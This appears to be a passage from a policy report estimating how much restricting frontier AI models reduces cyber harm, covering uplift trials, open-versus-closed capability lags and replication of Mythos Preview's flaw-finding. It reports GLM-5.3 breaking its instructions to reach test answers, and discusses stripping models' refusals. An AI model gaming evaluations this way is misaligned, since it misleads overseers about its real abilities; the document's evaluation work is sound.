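Controlled trials of hacking are scarcer. AISI commissioned one, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted a series of cybersecurity challenges. A follow-up paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that the uplift was not statistically significant. Most participants with AI still struggled, and almost none of them solved the harder challenges. A trial cannot measure uplift on challenges that nobody can solve with or without AI.

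In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with people who already had some skill. They recruited 40 participants for a penetration test, in which security workers attack a system with its owner's permission and report its weaknesses. They matched the participants into 20 pairs by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to use AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical simulated company network.

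The AI was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran inside Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out commands by itself. Yu and colleagues chose the model partly because it did not keep interrupting the work with safety refusals, a reason that would also appeal to an attacker.

People with AI found 15.3 weaknesses on average, compared with 5.6 for people without it, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the best individual score came from someone without AI. The results for the internal network, which nobody could reach directly from outside, are more relevant to estimating harm. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI (65%) found weaknesses there, compared with three of the 20 without it (15%). That is an uplift of 50 percentage points, but with so few people, the rough 95% interval is 24 to 76. The AI help cost about $7.50 a person.

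The results of the two trials may be compatible. All 40 penetration testers broke into the outer part of the network, so the model could add to skills they already had. RAND's participants were less skilled. AI had also improved by the time of the later trial, and Sperisen and colleagues found that the systems of April 2026 made hacking possible for far more people than the models of 2025 did, including people with no special expertise.

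This progress is one reason why tests of models working alone have largely replaced human trials in cyber. If an AI agent can carry out an attack by itself, the skill of the person who starts it matters much less. Such tests are also faster and cheaper. Recruiting and supervising 157 people takes months, while a laboratory can run a new model on a simulated network soon after its release, repeat the attempt many times and compare it with other models under the same conditions.

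But a test of the model alone can miss what a person adds. Yu and colleagues also had their model attack the network without human help. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person using it, but never got into the internal network. It kept working on one application that led nowhere, whereas some participants using the model told it to try something else. This was a single run, so the failure may have been bad luck. On the biology questions, however, people usually did worse than the models they were using. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a model's score on its own is either the most or the least that a person could achieve with it.

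### What these trials leave out

Neither of the two biology trials had an open-weight arm. Hong and colleagues blocked every model except those from three American companies, to keep the quality of the AI help as consistent as possible. Zhang and colleagues let participants combine many models, but the main ones were closed. Both trials measured how much the models helped compared with internet access alone, so neither can show how much of that benefit would remain if participants had to switch to an open-weight model.

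The trial by Yu and colleagues comes closer to the comparison a regulator needs between closed and open models. DeepSeek usually publishes its models' weights, and if it did so for the version tested, the trial measured how much an open-weight model adds to human skill. But the trial had no arm with a closed model, so it provides only half of the comparison.

Only a trial that randomly assigns people from the same group to one model or the other can show how much of a difference in uplift comes from the models themselves. Suppose a closed model produced an uplift of 60 points in a different trial. The 10-point gap between that and the 50 points here could come from the models, but it could equally come from more skilled participants, an easier network or a longer working day.

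The internet-only control is also becoming artificial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that control participants may encounter AI without looking for it, because search engines and websites now contain so much of it, and that they can use a chatbot at home. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted using AI occasionally.

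### A trial with three arms

The missing trial would assign people at random to three arms:

1. The internet, without AI.
2. The internet and the best open-weight model.
3. The internet and the restricted model.

The difference between the second and third arms is the counterfactual uplift, and the researchers should name it as the main outcome in advance. The first arm helps interpret the result. If the two AI arms do equally well and both do far better than the internet arm, the open-weight model is a good substitute. If all three arms do equally badly, the task may have been too hard for anyone, as some of RAND's challenges seem to have been.

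A real attacker could combine the two models, so strictly the third arm should have both. That complicates the trial, and a regulator might reasonably leave it for a second trial.

The comparison is only fair if everything except the model is the same. Both AI arms need the same interface, the same tools and a similar computing budget, because a stronger model in badly designed software can easily perform worse than a weaker one in good software. Both models should also run without safeguards. The developer of the restricted model would have to switch off its filters, and the researchers would have to remove the open-weight model's refusals, as an attacker could. The researchers can then estimate separately how often people get past the restricted model's safeguards.

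This design also lets researchers avoid telling participants which arm they are in, because both arms use a model through identical screens. Earlier trials could not do this because, as Zhang and colleagues note, no placebo exists for a chatbot, and people who know they have AI may try harder or feel more confident.

Models can also change during a trial. In the laboratory trial, participants in the AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed. Researchers can easily do this with an open-weight model because they hold their own copy, but with a closed model they depend on the developer to keep that version running.

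*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends publishing scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, with uncertainty intervals. In a three-arm trial, this means also running both models alone on the same task. If the model that does better alone also helps people more, later tests of models alone become easier to trust as a guide to how much they help people.

The same design could measure what defenders lose when a model is restricted, which, going by the formula, may matter more than anything attackers lose. A company that is giving vetted security teams access in stages could randomly choose which teams get it first, give the others the best open-weight model in the meantime, and count the flaws each group fixes in its normal work.

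### How many people it needs

For a comparison between two success rates, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance standard, which allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

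If 20% of people succeed with the internet and 40% with the restricted model, the formula gives 7.84 × [0.16 + 0.24] ÷ 0.2², or about 79 people per arm. If the restricted model is instead compared with an open-weight model that gets 30% of people to succeed, the formula gives 7.84 × [0.21 + 0.24] ÷ 0.1², or about 353 people per arm, which is more than four times as many for a gap half as large.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter standard for new findings, a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Meeting it requires about 70% more participants.

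| Success with one tool | Success with the other | People per arm, usual standard | People per arm, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 134 |
| 30% | 40% | 353 | 600 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,372 | 2,331 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 733 |

The median trial size that Paskov and colleagues recorded was 110 people, which falls far short of this. In a trial of that size with two equal arms, if 30% succeeded with the open-weight model, about 56% would have to succeed with the restricted one for the trial to reliably detect the difference.

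The internet arm can be smaller, with about 60 people, if 10% succeed with the internet and 30% with the open-weight model. The whole trial would then need 353 + 353 + 60 = 766 people, plus extra people to allow for those who drop out or miss too many sessions, who made up 16% of participants in the laboratory trial.

A hacking trial with 766 people is affordable. Yu and colleagues paid each participant about $150 for the eight-hour test, and at that rate the trial would cost about $115,000. Repeating the eight weeks of laboratory work with as many people would cost about $3.3 million, excluding equipment. This assumes 156 hours per person at $28 an hour, the lower of the two rates that Zhang and colleagues paid. A regulator who can pay for only one such trial should probably start with hacking.

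Even a trial of this size could not prove that the two models are equally useful. If 30% of people succeeded in each AI arm, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +7 percentage points. The regulator should decide beforehand how large a difference would justify a restriction, then check whether the interval excludes it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) disputes that uplift trials should aim for statistical power. It argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense here, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. One reason it gives is that regulators do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision. This argument seems weak for restrictions, because the officials who suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 faced such a decision. Still, detailed description is useful alongside the numbers,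 because without transcripts nobody would know that the laboratory trial's participants were getting wrong DNA sequences.

### Attackers, training and rare success

Undergraduates who answer an advertisement may be less determined than terrorists or professional criminals, who may also work in a team and spend a year on a project. The participants in the computer study earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good results, and *STREAM* warns that incentives can change performance dramatically. Weak motivation probably lowers success in every arm. Its effect on the difference between two models is harder to predict, because a determined attacker might get more out of the better model, or might work around the weaknesses of the worse one.

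Researchers can partly deal with this by recruiting people at several levels of skill and reporting the results for each level separately. Each level then needs enough people of its own, so using three levels would roughly triple the size of the trial.

Training matters for a similar reason. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), novices in a live hacking contest wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks, while experts got more from the models. The four-hour course in the laboratory trial may not have been enough, since 40% of the participants given AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But people who used the models more were not clearly better at keeping cells alive.

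One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people often confuse how well users do with a model today with how well they will do after a few years of practice. A regulator deciding on a six-month restriction mostly needs to know how well they do today. Performance after practice matters more for the release of open weights, which is permanent. A trial could address both by giving some participants several weeks of practice before they start.

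A low success rate is a harder problem, because when only one person in 20 completes the task, most participants contribute almost no information about the difference between the arms. Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by choosing an easier task or by recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. But a model may help with the early steps and be useless at the last one, so researchers should always report the final step separately, even if few people complete it.

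### What a 2025 trial shows about today's open-weight models

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. If the lag is similar in biology, open-weight models were catching up with the closed models used in the trial at about the time the results came out.

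The trial's AI arm used the best closed models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers off, which is roughly what a person could get from an open-weight model by early 2026. The result can therefore serve as a rough estimate of how much the open substitute helps, with little or no increase in completed work and perhaps 1.4 times the success on a typical task. The trial did not measure how much more a model restricted in 2026 would help.

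The estimate is probably too low for the open-weight models of December 2026, because the models have had most of another year to improve and users have had more practice. There is also at least one reason to lower it. Sixty per cent of the AI arm uploaded images, and GLM-5.2 can only read text, so it may be less useful to someone looking at a dish of cells than a model that can read images, even if the two score similarly on written questions.

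Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping one trial running and adding new models to it, as medical researchers add new treatments to platform trials. The task and the recruitment would stay the same, and each important new model would get its own arm. One open-weight model could stay in the trial throughout as a fixed comparison, since its weights will still be available years later. If people using that old model began to succeed more often, the researchers would know that the users had improved.

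## How many months open models trail closed ones

A restriction stops preventing further harm once an open-weight model catches up with the restricted one, so a regulator has to forecast when that will happen. Researchers measure how quickly open-weight models have caught up so far by running them and closed models through the same tests and comparing release dates.

The lag is the number of months between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model to reach the same score. If an open-weight model released in June scores 60%, and the first closed model to reach 60% came out in February, the lag is four months.

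The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the benchmark. In late 2025 CAISI compared two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, on two cyber benchmarks. gpt-oss scored higher on Cybench, 49.5 to 40.0, but lower on CVE-Bench, 42.2 to 50.5. Also, once the best models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer shows which of them is better, and scores on a harder replacement can't be compared directly with the old ones.

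### One scale for models and tasks

*Item response theory* helps with both problems. Education researchers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, both in points on the same scale, and picks the values that best fit the results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance with easier tasks. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests have enough models in common to connect them. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

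CAISI uses a method inspired by this theory. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is b, the model's chance of success is roughly

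P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − θ) ÷ 400))

| Chance with the weaker model | Chance with a model 400 points better | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 8 |
| 10% | 53% | 43 |
| 50% | 91% | 41 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

A 400-point gap between two models makes a big difference in success rate on a task that the weaker model solves one time in ten, and a small difference on a task that it almost never solves. The formula for prevented harm uses this difference in percentage points, so a regulator needs to know how hard the attack is as well as how far apart the two models are.

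A single ability score, like any average, can also hide a weakness at one step that stops a whole attack.

### Epoch AI's general index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the estimate to four months and 8 points for the period since January. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap.

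Two open-weight models released 13 days apart show how much a lag can depend on small differences in score. These are their figures in the May data from Epoch AI:

| Open-weight model | Release | Score (interval) | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 (147.55 to 157.07) | GPT-5, 150.00, August 2025 | 8 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 (148.44 to 159.28) | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.45, November 2025 | 5 months |

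Kimi K2.6 scored only 1.7 points higher than GLM-5.1, but its lag is three months shorter because closed models hardly improved on this index between August and early November 2025 and then jumped. The lag is counted from August for an open-weight model that scores just below GPT-5, but from a later release for one that scores slightly above it. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.3 points higher, it would have passed both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro (150.21), and its lag would have dropped from eight months to under five.

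The intervals are far wider than that, at about 10 points each. GLM-5.1 would match GPT-5 at the bottom of its interval and GPT-5.4 Pro, released only a month before it, at the top, so its lag could be anywhere from one month to eight. This range probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because some errors affect every model's score in the same direction and cancel out in a comparison. Even so, a one-month difference between two estimates is too small to mean much.

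The scores also change as Epoch AI updates the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.16 at its high setting in the October data and 147.27 in the May data, while GPT-5's best score was 150.00 in both. In October, Epoch AI could describe the 7-point gap as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but by May those two models were less than 3 points apart. So the increase from three months to four may be real, or it may come from the revisions.

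Both lags in the table are longer than the four-month average, so that average evidently depends on other models too, or on a looser definition of a match.

### Looking forward from the closed model

These lags are all measured from an open-weight model back to an earlier closed model. A regulator considering restricting a particular closed model needs to know how long it will be until the first open-weight model equals it.

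Measuring the lag forward from a closed model's release can give quite a different answer from measuring it back from an open model's release. In the May data, the first open-weight model to score above GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, eight and a half months after GPT-5's release. Measuring back from Kimi K2.6 gives only five months, because the calculation pairs it with Gemini 3 Pro. But Kimi K2.6 scored almost two points lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro still had no open-weight equal after five months.

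When closed models improve in jumps, the first closed model to equal or exceed an open-weight model's score is usually somewhat better than the open-weight model, so open models take longer than the published lag to match that closed model. A regulator who uses a published lag to forecast when a substitute for a restricted model will appear will tend to expect it too early.

### AISI's cyber tests

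A general index is a poor measure of whether a model can help with an attack, so the cyber measurements matter more here. In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber capability. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at its release, with earlier closed models.

AISI used 70 narrow tasks from its set of 96, choosing those that allowed comparisons with older models. Each task tests a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with at least three years' experience, and eight an expert with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at each task.

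GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. Import AI (2026) puts the gap with Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Raising the computing budget per attempt twentyfold and using all 96 tasks did not change which closed models the two open models matched.

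AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best closed models even when it was new.

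The combined estimate is 4 to 7 months because the narrow tasks showed a gap of four months and the range showed seven. AISI's earlier internal tests found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a stalled model lacks the skill for the next step or has the skill but loses track of a long plan. The difference matters to a regulator because an attacker could fix the second problem by supervising the model, as some of the penetration testers did in the trial by Yu and colleagues.

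The networks are also easier to attack than many real ones, because they have no defenders or defensive software and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. This affects how well scores predict success in real attacks more than it affects the lag, since closed and open-weight models face the same network. But a harder network could widen the gap if the weaker model relies more on its mistakes going unnoticed.

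### What the cheaper model can make up by repetition

The open-weight models in AISI's study were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the average costs were:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

A full attempt at the range cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with either Opus model. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, and an attacker's costs could differ.

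Low prices can partly make up for low ability because an attacker can afford more attempts. If a model completes an attack one time in ten and the attempts are independent, nine attempts give it a 61% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by a model that succeeds six times in ten. A regulator who compares success rates per attempt would then overestimate how much the restriction achieves.

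But repeated attempts do not help a model that fails at the same step every time, as GLM-5.2 seems to have done on the range. Failed attempts on a real network may also alert the defenders, and an attacker often cannot try again after that.

### A short lag with a large gap

CAISI's own assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, rated its cyber ability as equal to that of a closed model four months older, which agrees with AISI's result on the narrow tasks. But the gap looks much larger on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, where CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 and Mythos Preview 57.2. The joint assessment with AISI a month later put GLM-5.2 at 24%.

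Both can be true, mainly because GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February, which preceded Mythos Preview's jump in April.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI points out that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, with both models scoring close to the maximum. Harder benchmarks later showed a large difference in their ability to develop attacks. Likewise, an average over many tasks that most good models can solve will make GLM-5.2 look similar to a much stronger model, while ExploitBench shows the difference between them.

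The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, from July 2026, shows the same thing in more detail. It used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code and gives credit for each stage on the way to a complete attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, less than half the 76.2% average of the top US models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the last stage, which gives the attacker control of the target, for none of the 41 flaws, while the top models completed it for 20 on average. On this test, Kimi K3 was therefore no substitute for the top models for an attacker who needs a complete attack and cannot finish one himself.

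Results were less one-sided on the 32-step range, where the top US models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do that in April, so the lag was only about three months when measured by first success. The lag in reliability was longer, since the two best publicly released closed models completed the range in six and seven attempts out of ten.

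Regulators should therefore ask for separate lags for the average score, the first complete success and reliable success, all for the same pair of models. Someone worried about a single catastrophic attack might care most about the first success, but reliability matters more for criminals who attack hundreds of companies and need the attacks to pay.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

GLM-5.3 was the next model to take the lead among open-weight models on cyber. In October, Barry put it 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. If Barry measured that gap from GLM-5.3's release on 28 August, the model matched the best closed models from around February and still trailed Mythos Preview.

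Anthropic's researchers saw a smaller gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as able to build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview can, which would make the lag between four and five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about it. The two views may still be compatible, because Fasano and colleagues looked at whether GLM-5.3 has this ability, while Barry compared scores, and a model can have the same ability as another but be worse at it.

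In December 2026 an open-weight model performed similarly to a restricted one on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 5 November, just under five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held", while the models anyone can download had become more capable.

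This is a useful check on AISI's July estimate. A lag of 4 to 7 months implies that an open-weight model would match Mythos 5 between early October and early January, and one was released in that window. This is only one case, but the estimate was made before the open-weight model came out. The comparison also starts from a restricted model, as a regulator's would.

The comparison covers only three ranges, so Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 may still differ on other tasks, such as finding unknown flaws. Moonshot had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber ability before release, and the model would probably have done somewhat better without the cuts.

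By November, Mythos 5 was no longer close to the best closed models. Neither it nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest range. A week before that result, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models solved its hardest range to date, presumably the same one, in every completed run. That network has no deliberately planted way in. An order suspending Mythos 5 in December 2026 would take little capability from an attacker who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, at least for network attacks like these, but suspending GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off could take away much more.

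### What makes a lag look too long or too short

AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers have no reason to stop there, and can write better instructions, add tools and train the model further, which they can't do to the same extent with a closed model. This makes the measured lag too long. During a plateau like the one in late 2025, even a slight underestimate can add months to it.

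Testers usually switch off closed models' safeguards. This is the right way to compare ability, but most attackers can only use the public version, which has its safeguards on. Open-weight models therefore trail closed ones by less in the help an attacker can get in practice, and they are already ahead on some requests that closed models always block.

ExploitBench and many general benchmarks are public, so a developer may train on the answers, deliberately or by accident. The model then scores well without having the ability being tested. If this happens more with open-weight models than with closed ones, it makes the lag look too short. If it happens equally with both, it distorts the scores but not necessarily the lag.

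Models can also cheat during the test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions to reach some of its answers. A score that counts those answers as successes overstates the skill the test was meant to measure. An attacker would not mind the rule-breaking, but a shortcut in a test environment may not exist on a real target.

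Closed developers often have better models than the ones they release. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*, Epoch AI says this makes the gap look smaller than it is. That seriously biases comparisons of which companies are ahead, but it matters less to a regulator estimating prevented harm, because attackers cannot use an unreleased model. The relevant months are those in which attackers could have used the closed model and had nothing as good. To measure how long a company's own defenders have had a head start, a regulator should count from when the company first had the model rather than from its release.

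The measured lag also depends on the end date. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro 13 days before releasing its weights, so the model's lag behind Mythos 5 is four and a half months if measured to the announcement and almost five if measured to the release. Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, between those dates, nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's benchmark results on their own copy, and "open-weight" described only an intention. Most developers have kept such promises so far. Moonshot also announced Kimi K3 before publishing its weights, and TechInformed confirmed that the company later published them.

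Test results may also reach regulators weeks after an open model is released. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 came out seven weeks after the model, and AISI's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about a month after the weights. If open models trail closed ones by five months, a regulator who waits for such results before lifting a restriction could keep it in place a fifth to a third longer than it does any good.

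The choice of index changes the estimated lag the most. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a general index from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro did not trail GPT-6 Astra, but it apparently cannot solve a cyber range that GPT-6 Astra solves. A general index is therefore a poor basis for deciding on a cyber restriction, and neither a general index nor a cyber one gives a reliable estimate of the lag in biology.

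### Whether the lag will last

| Published | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Cyber | About 5 months behind Mythos 5 |

AISI and Epoch AI use different tasks and methods, so only changes within one organisation's series mean much, and the cyber rows shouldn't be read as a lag that grew in the autumn and then shrank. In AISI's series, the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, then changed little. Over a longer period the lag has varied more. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, which include most of the best open-weight ones, have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

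Open models may be catching up partly by copying closed ones. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggested that this could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak on cyber, since it may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge and programming. Fable 5's classifiers would have left fewer answers about cyberattacks to copy. If so, blocking such answers also slows down open substitutes.

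Later models are evidence against a large effect of this kind. Only vetted partners could see Mythos 5's unrestricted answers on cyber, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on AISI's ranges after about the usual delay. Even after the cyber cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own test of exploiting flaws. Maier attributes the improvement over Kimi K3 mainly to giving the same underlying model much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot could still have copied general skills from Fable 5, which was public, and cyber ability may have followed from those. But withholding the dangerous answers themselves does not seem to have added much to the delay.

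Limited computing power could also slow open models. US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, although Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that the controls cover. So far, open-weight developers have managed with much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's data, training Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computing power. A chip shortage might matter more in future if progress depends increasingly on reinforcement learning, which can also use a lot of computing power. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that at least one Chinese company could obtain a substantial amount of it in 2026.

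The lag also depends on whether developers keep publishing their weights. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber ability, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). That would rule out an open-weight model better at hacking than every closed one, but Moonshot could still publish one that matches the best closed model a day after that model's release. Draft Chinese export controls from October would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. If officials applied them to published weights, the cyber lag could grow quickly.

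One company's decision can change the lag by months. Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but a year later it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own services. Muse Spark scored 155.11 on Epoch AI's index, well above any open-weight model listed for that month in the table of examples, and the first closed models at that level had come out two months earlier. Had Meta published the weights, the general lag in April 2026 would have been two months instead of five to eight. The lag could likewise grow by months if Moonshot stopped publishing weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, though, and a regulator would still have to count it as the substitute for every model it already matches.

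## Tests of whether open models can repeat a restricted model's cyber work

A capability lag summarises performance on many tasks, but officials and companies usually restrict a model because of a few striking things it did. Researchers can test directly whether a cheaper or open-weight model can do the same work. If it can, attackers could probably have done that work without the restricted model.

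In April 2026, several groups tested whether open models could repeat Mythos Preview's cyber work. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it presented some of the flaws the model had found in widely used software. The most prominent was a 17-year-old mistake in FreeBSD, a free operating system, that let an attacker take complete control of some machines over a network. The model also found a subtler mistake in OpenBSD, another free operating system, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

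### Finding, confirming and exploiting a flaw

Attackers first have to find a flaw in the code. They then have to confirm it, because many suspicious-looking lines turn out to be harmless. Finally, they need an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as reading private files. Writing the exploit is often the hardest part, because modern software has layers of protection and an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get past them.

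Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on both finding unknown flaws and building exploits for them. Most attempts to repeat its work covered only finding flaws.

A model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, but the exploit it wrote worked only in a test environment. GLM-5.3's scores were also uneven in Z.ai's own tests, as summarised in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, where a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash, but trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires exploits.

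Defenders can fix a flaw without writing an exploit for it. If an open-weight model could find flaws as well as Mythos Preview but not exploit them, it would be a good substitute for defenders but a poor one for most attackers. Restricting Mythos Preview would then hinder defenders only slightly and could still prevent a good deal of harm.

### AISLE's test

The security company AISLE ran the best-known test, on eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

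The OpenBSD flaw was harder. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b explained it completely, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. The others missed important parts, and one called the code secure.

AISLE also asked seven of the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. All seven named a suitable general technique. None found Mythos Preview's way around the main practical obstacle, though a few proposed other ways. Nobody ran any of the proposals, so they may not work.

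The main objection is that AISLE told the models where to look. It extracted the function (a short, named block of code) that contained the flaw, explained where the function's data came from, and asked about security problems. Mythos Preview had to find that function in an entire operating system. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve in a fully independent search, but argues that a well-designed system goes through a program piece by piece, so it would eventually show the model this function anyway.

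That seems right, but such a system would also show the model thousands of functions without flaws. After AISLE published its results, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the corrected version of the FreeBSD function. AISLE then ran both versions through seven of the models, up to three times each. The models found the flaw in all 20 runs on the old code, but they also wrongly reported one in 13 of 19 runs on the corrected code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

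### How false alarms add up

Suppose a program has a million lines, in 20,000 functions of 50 lines each, and 10 of the functions contain a serious flaw. A tool that flags every flawed function and two thirds of the sound ones would flag those 10 and about 13,327 others, so only about one alert in 1,334 would be real. An expert who spent half an hour on each alert would need about 6,700 hours to check them all, or more than three years of full-time work.

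Without the tool, the expert could check functions at random and find a flaw in one of every 2,000. The tool therefore makes the search only 1.5 times as efficient, even though it would score 100% on a test that used only the flawed functions.

| False alarms on sound code | Total alerts | Alerts per real flaw | Hours to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 13,337 | 1,334 | 6,669 |
| 10% | 2,009 | 201 | 1,005 |
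| 1% | 210 | 21 | 105 |
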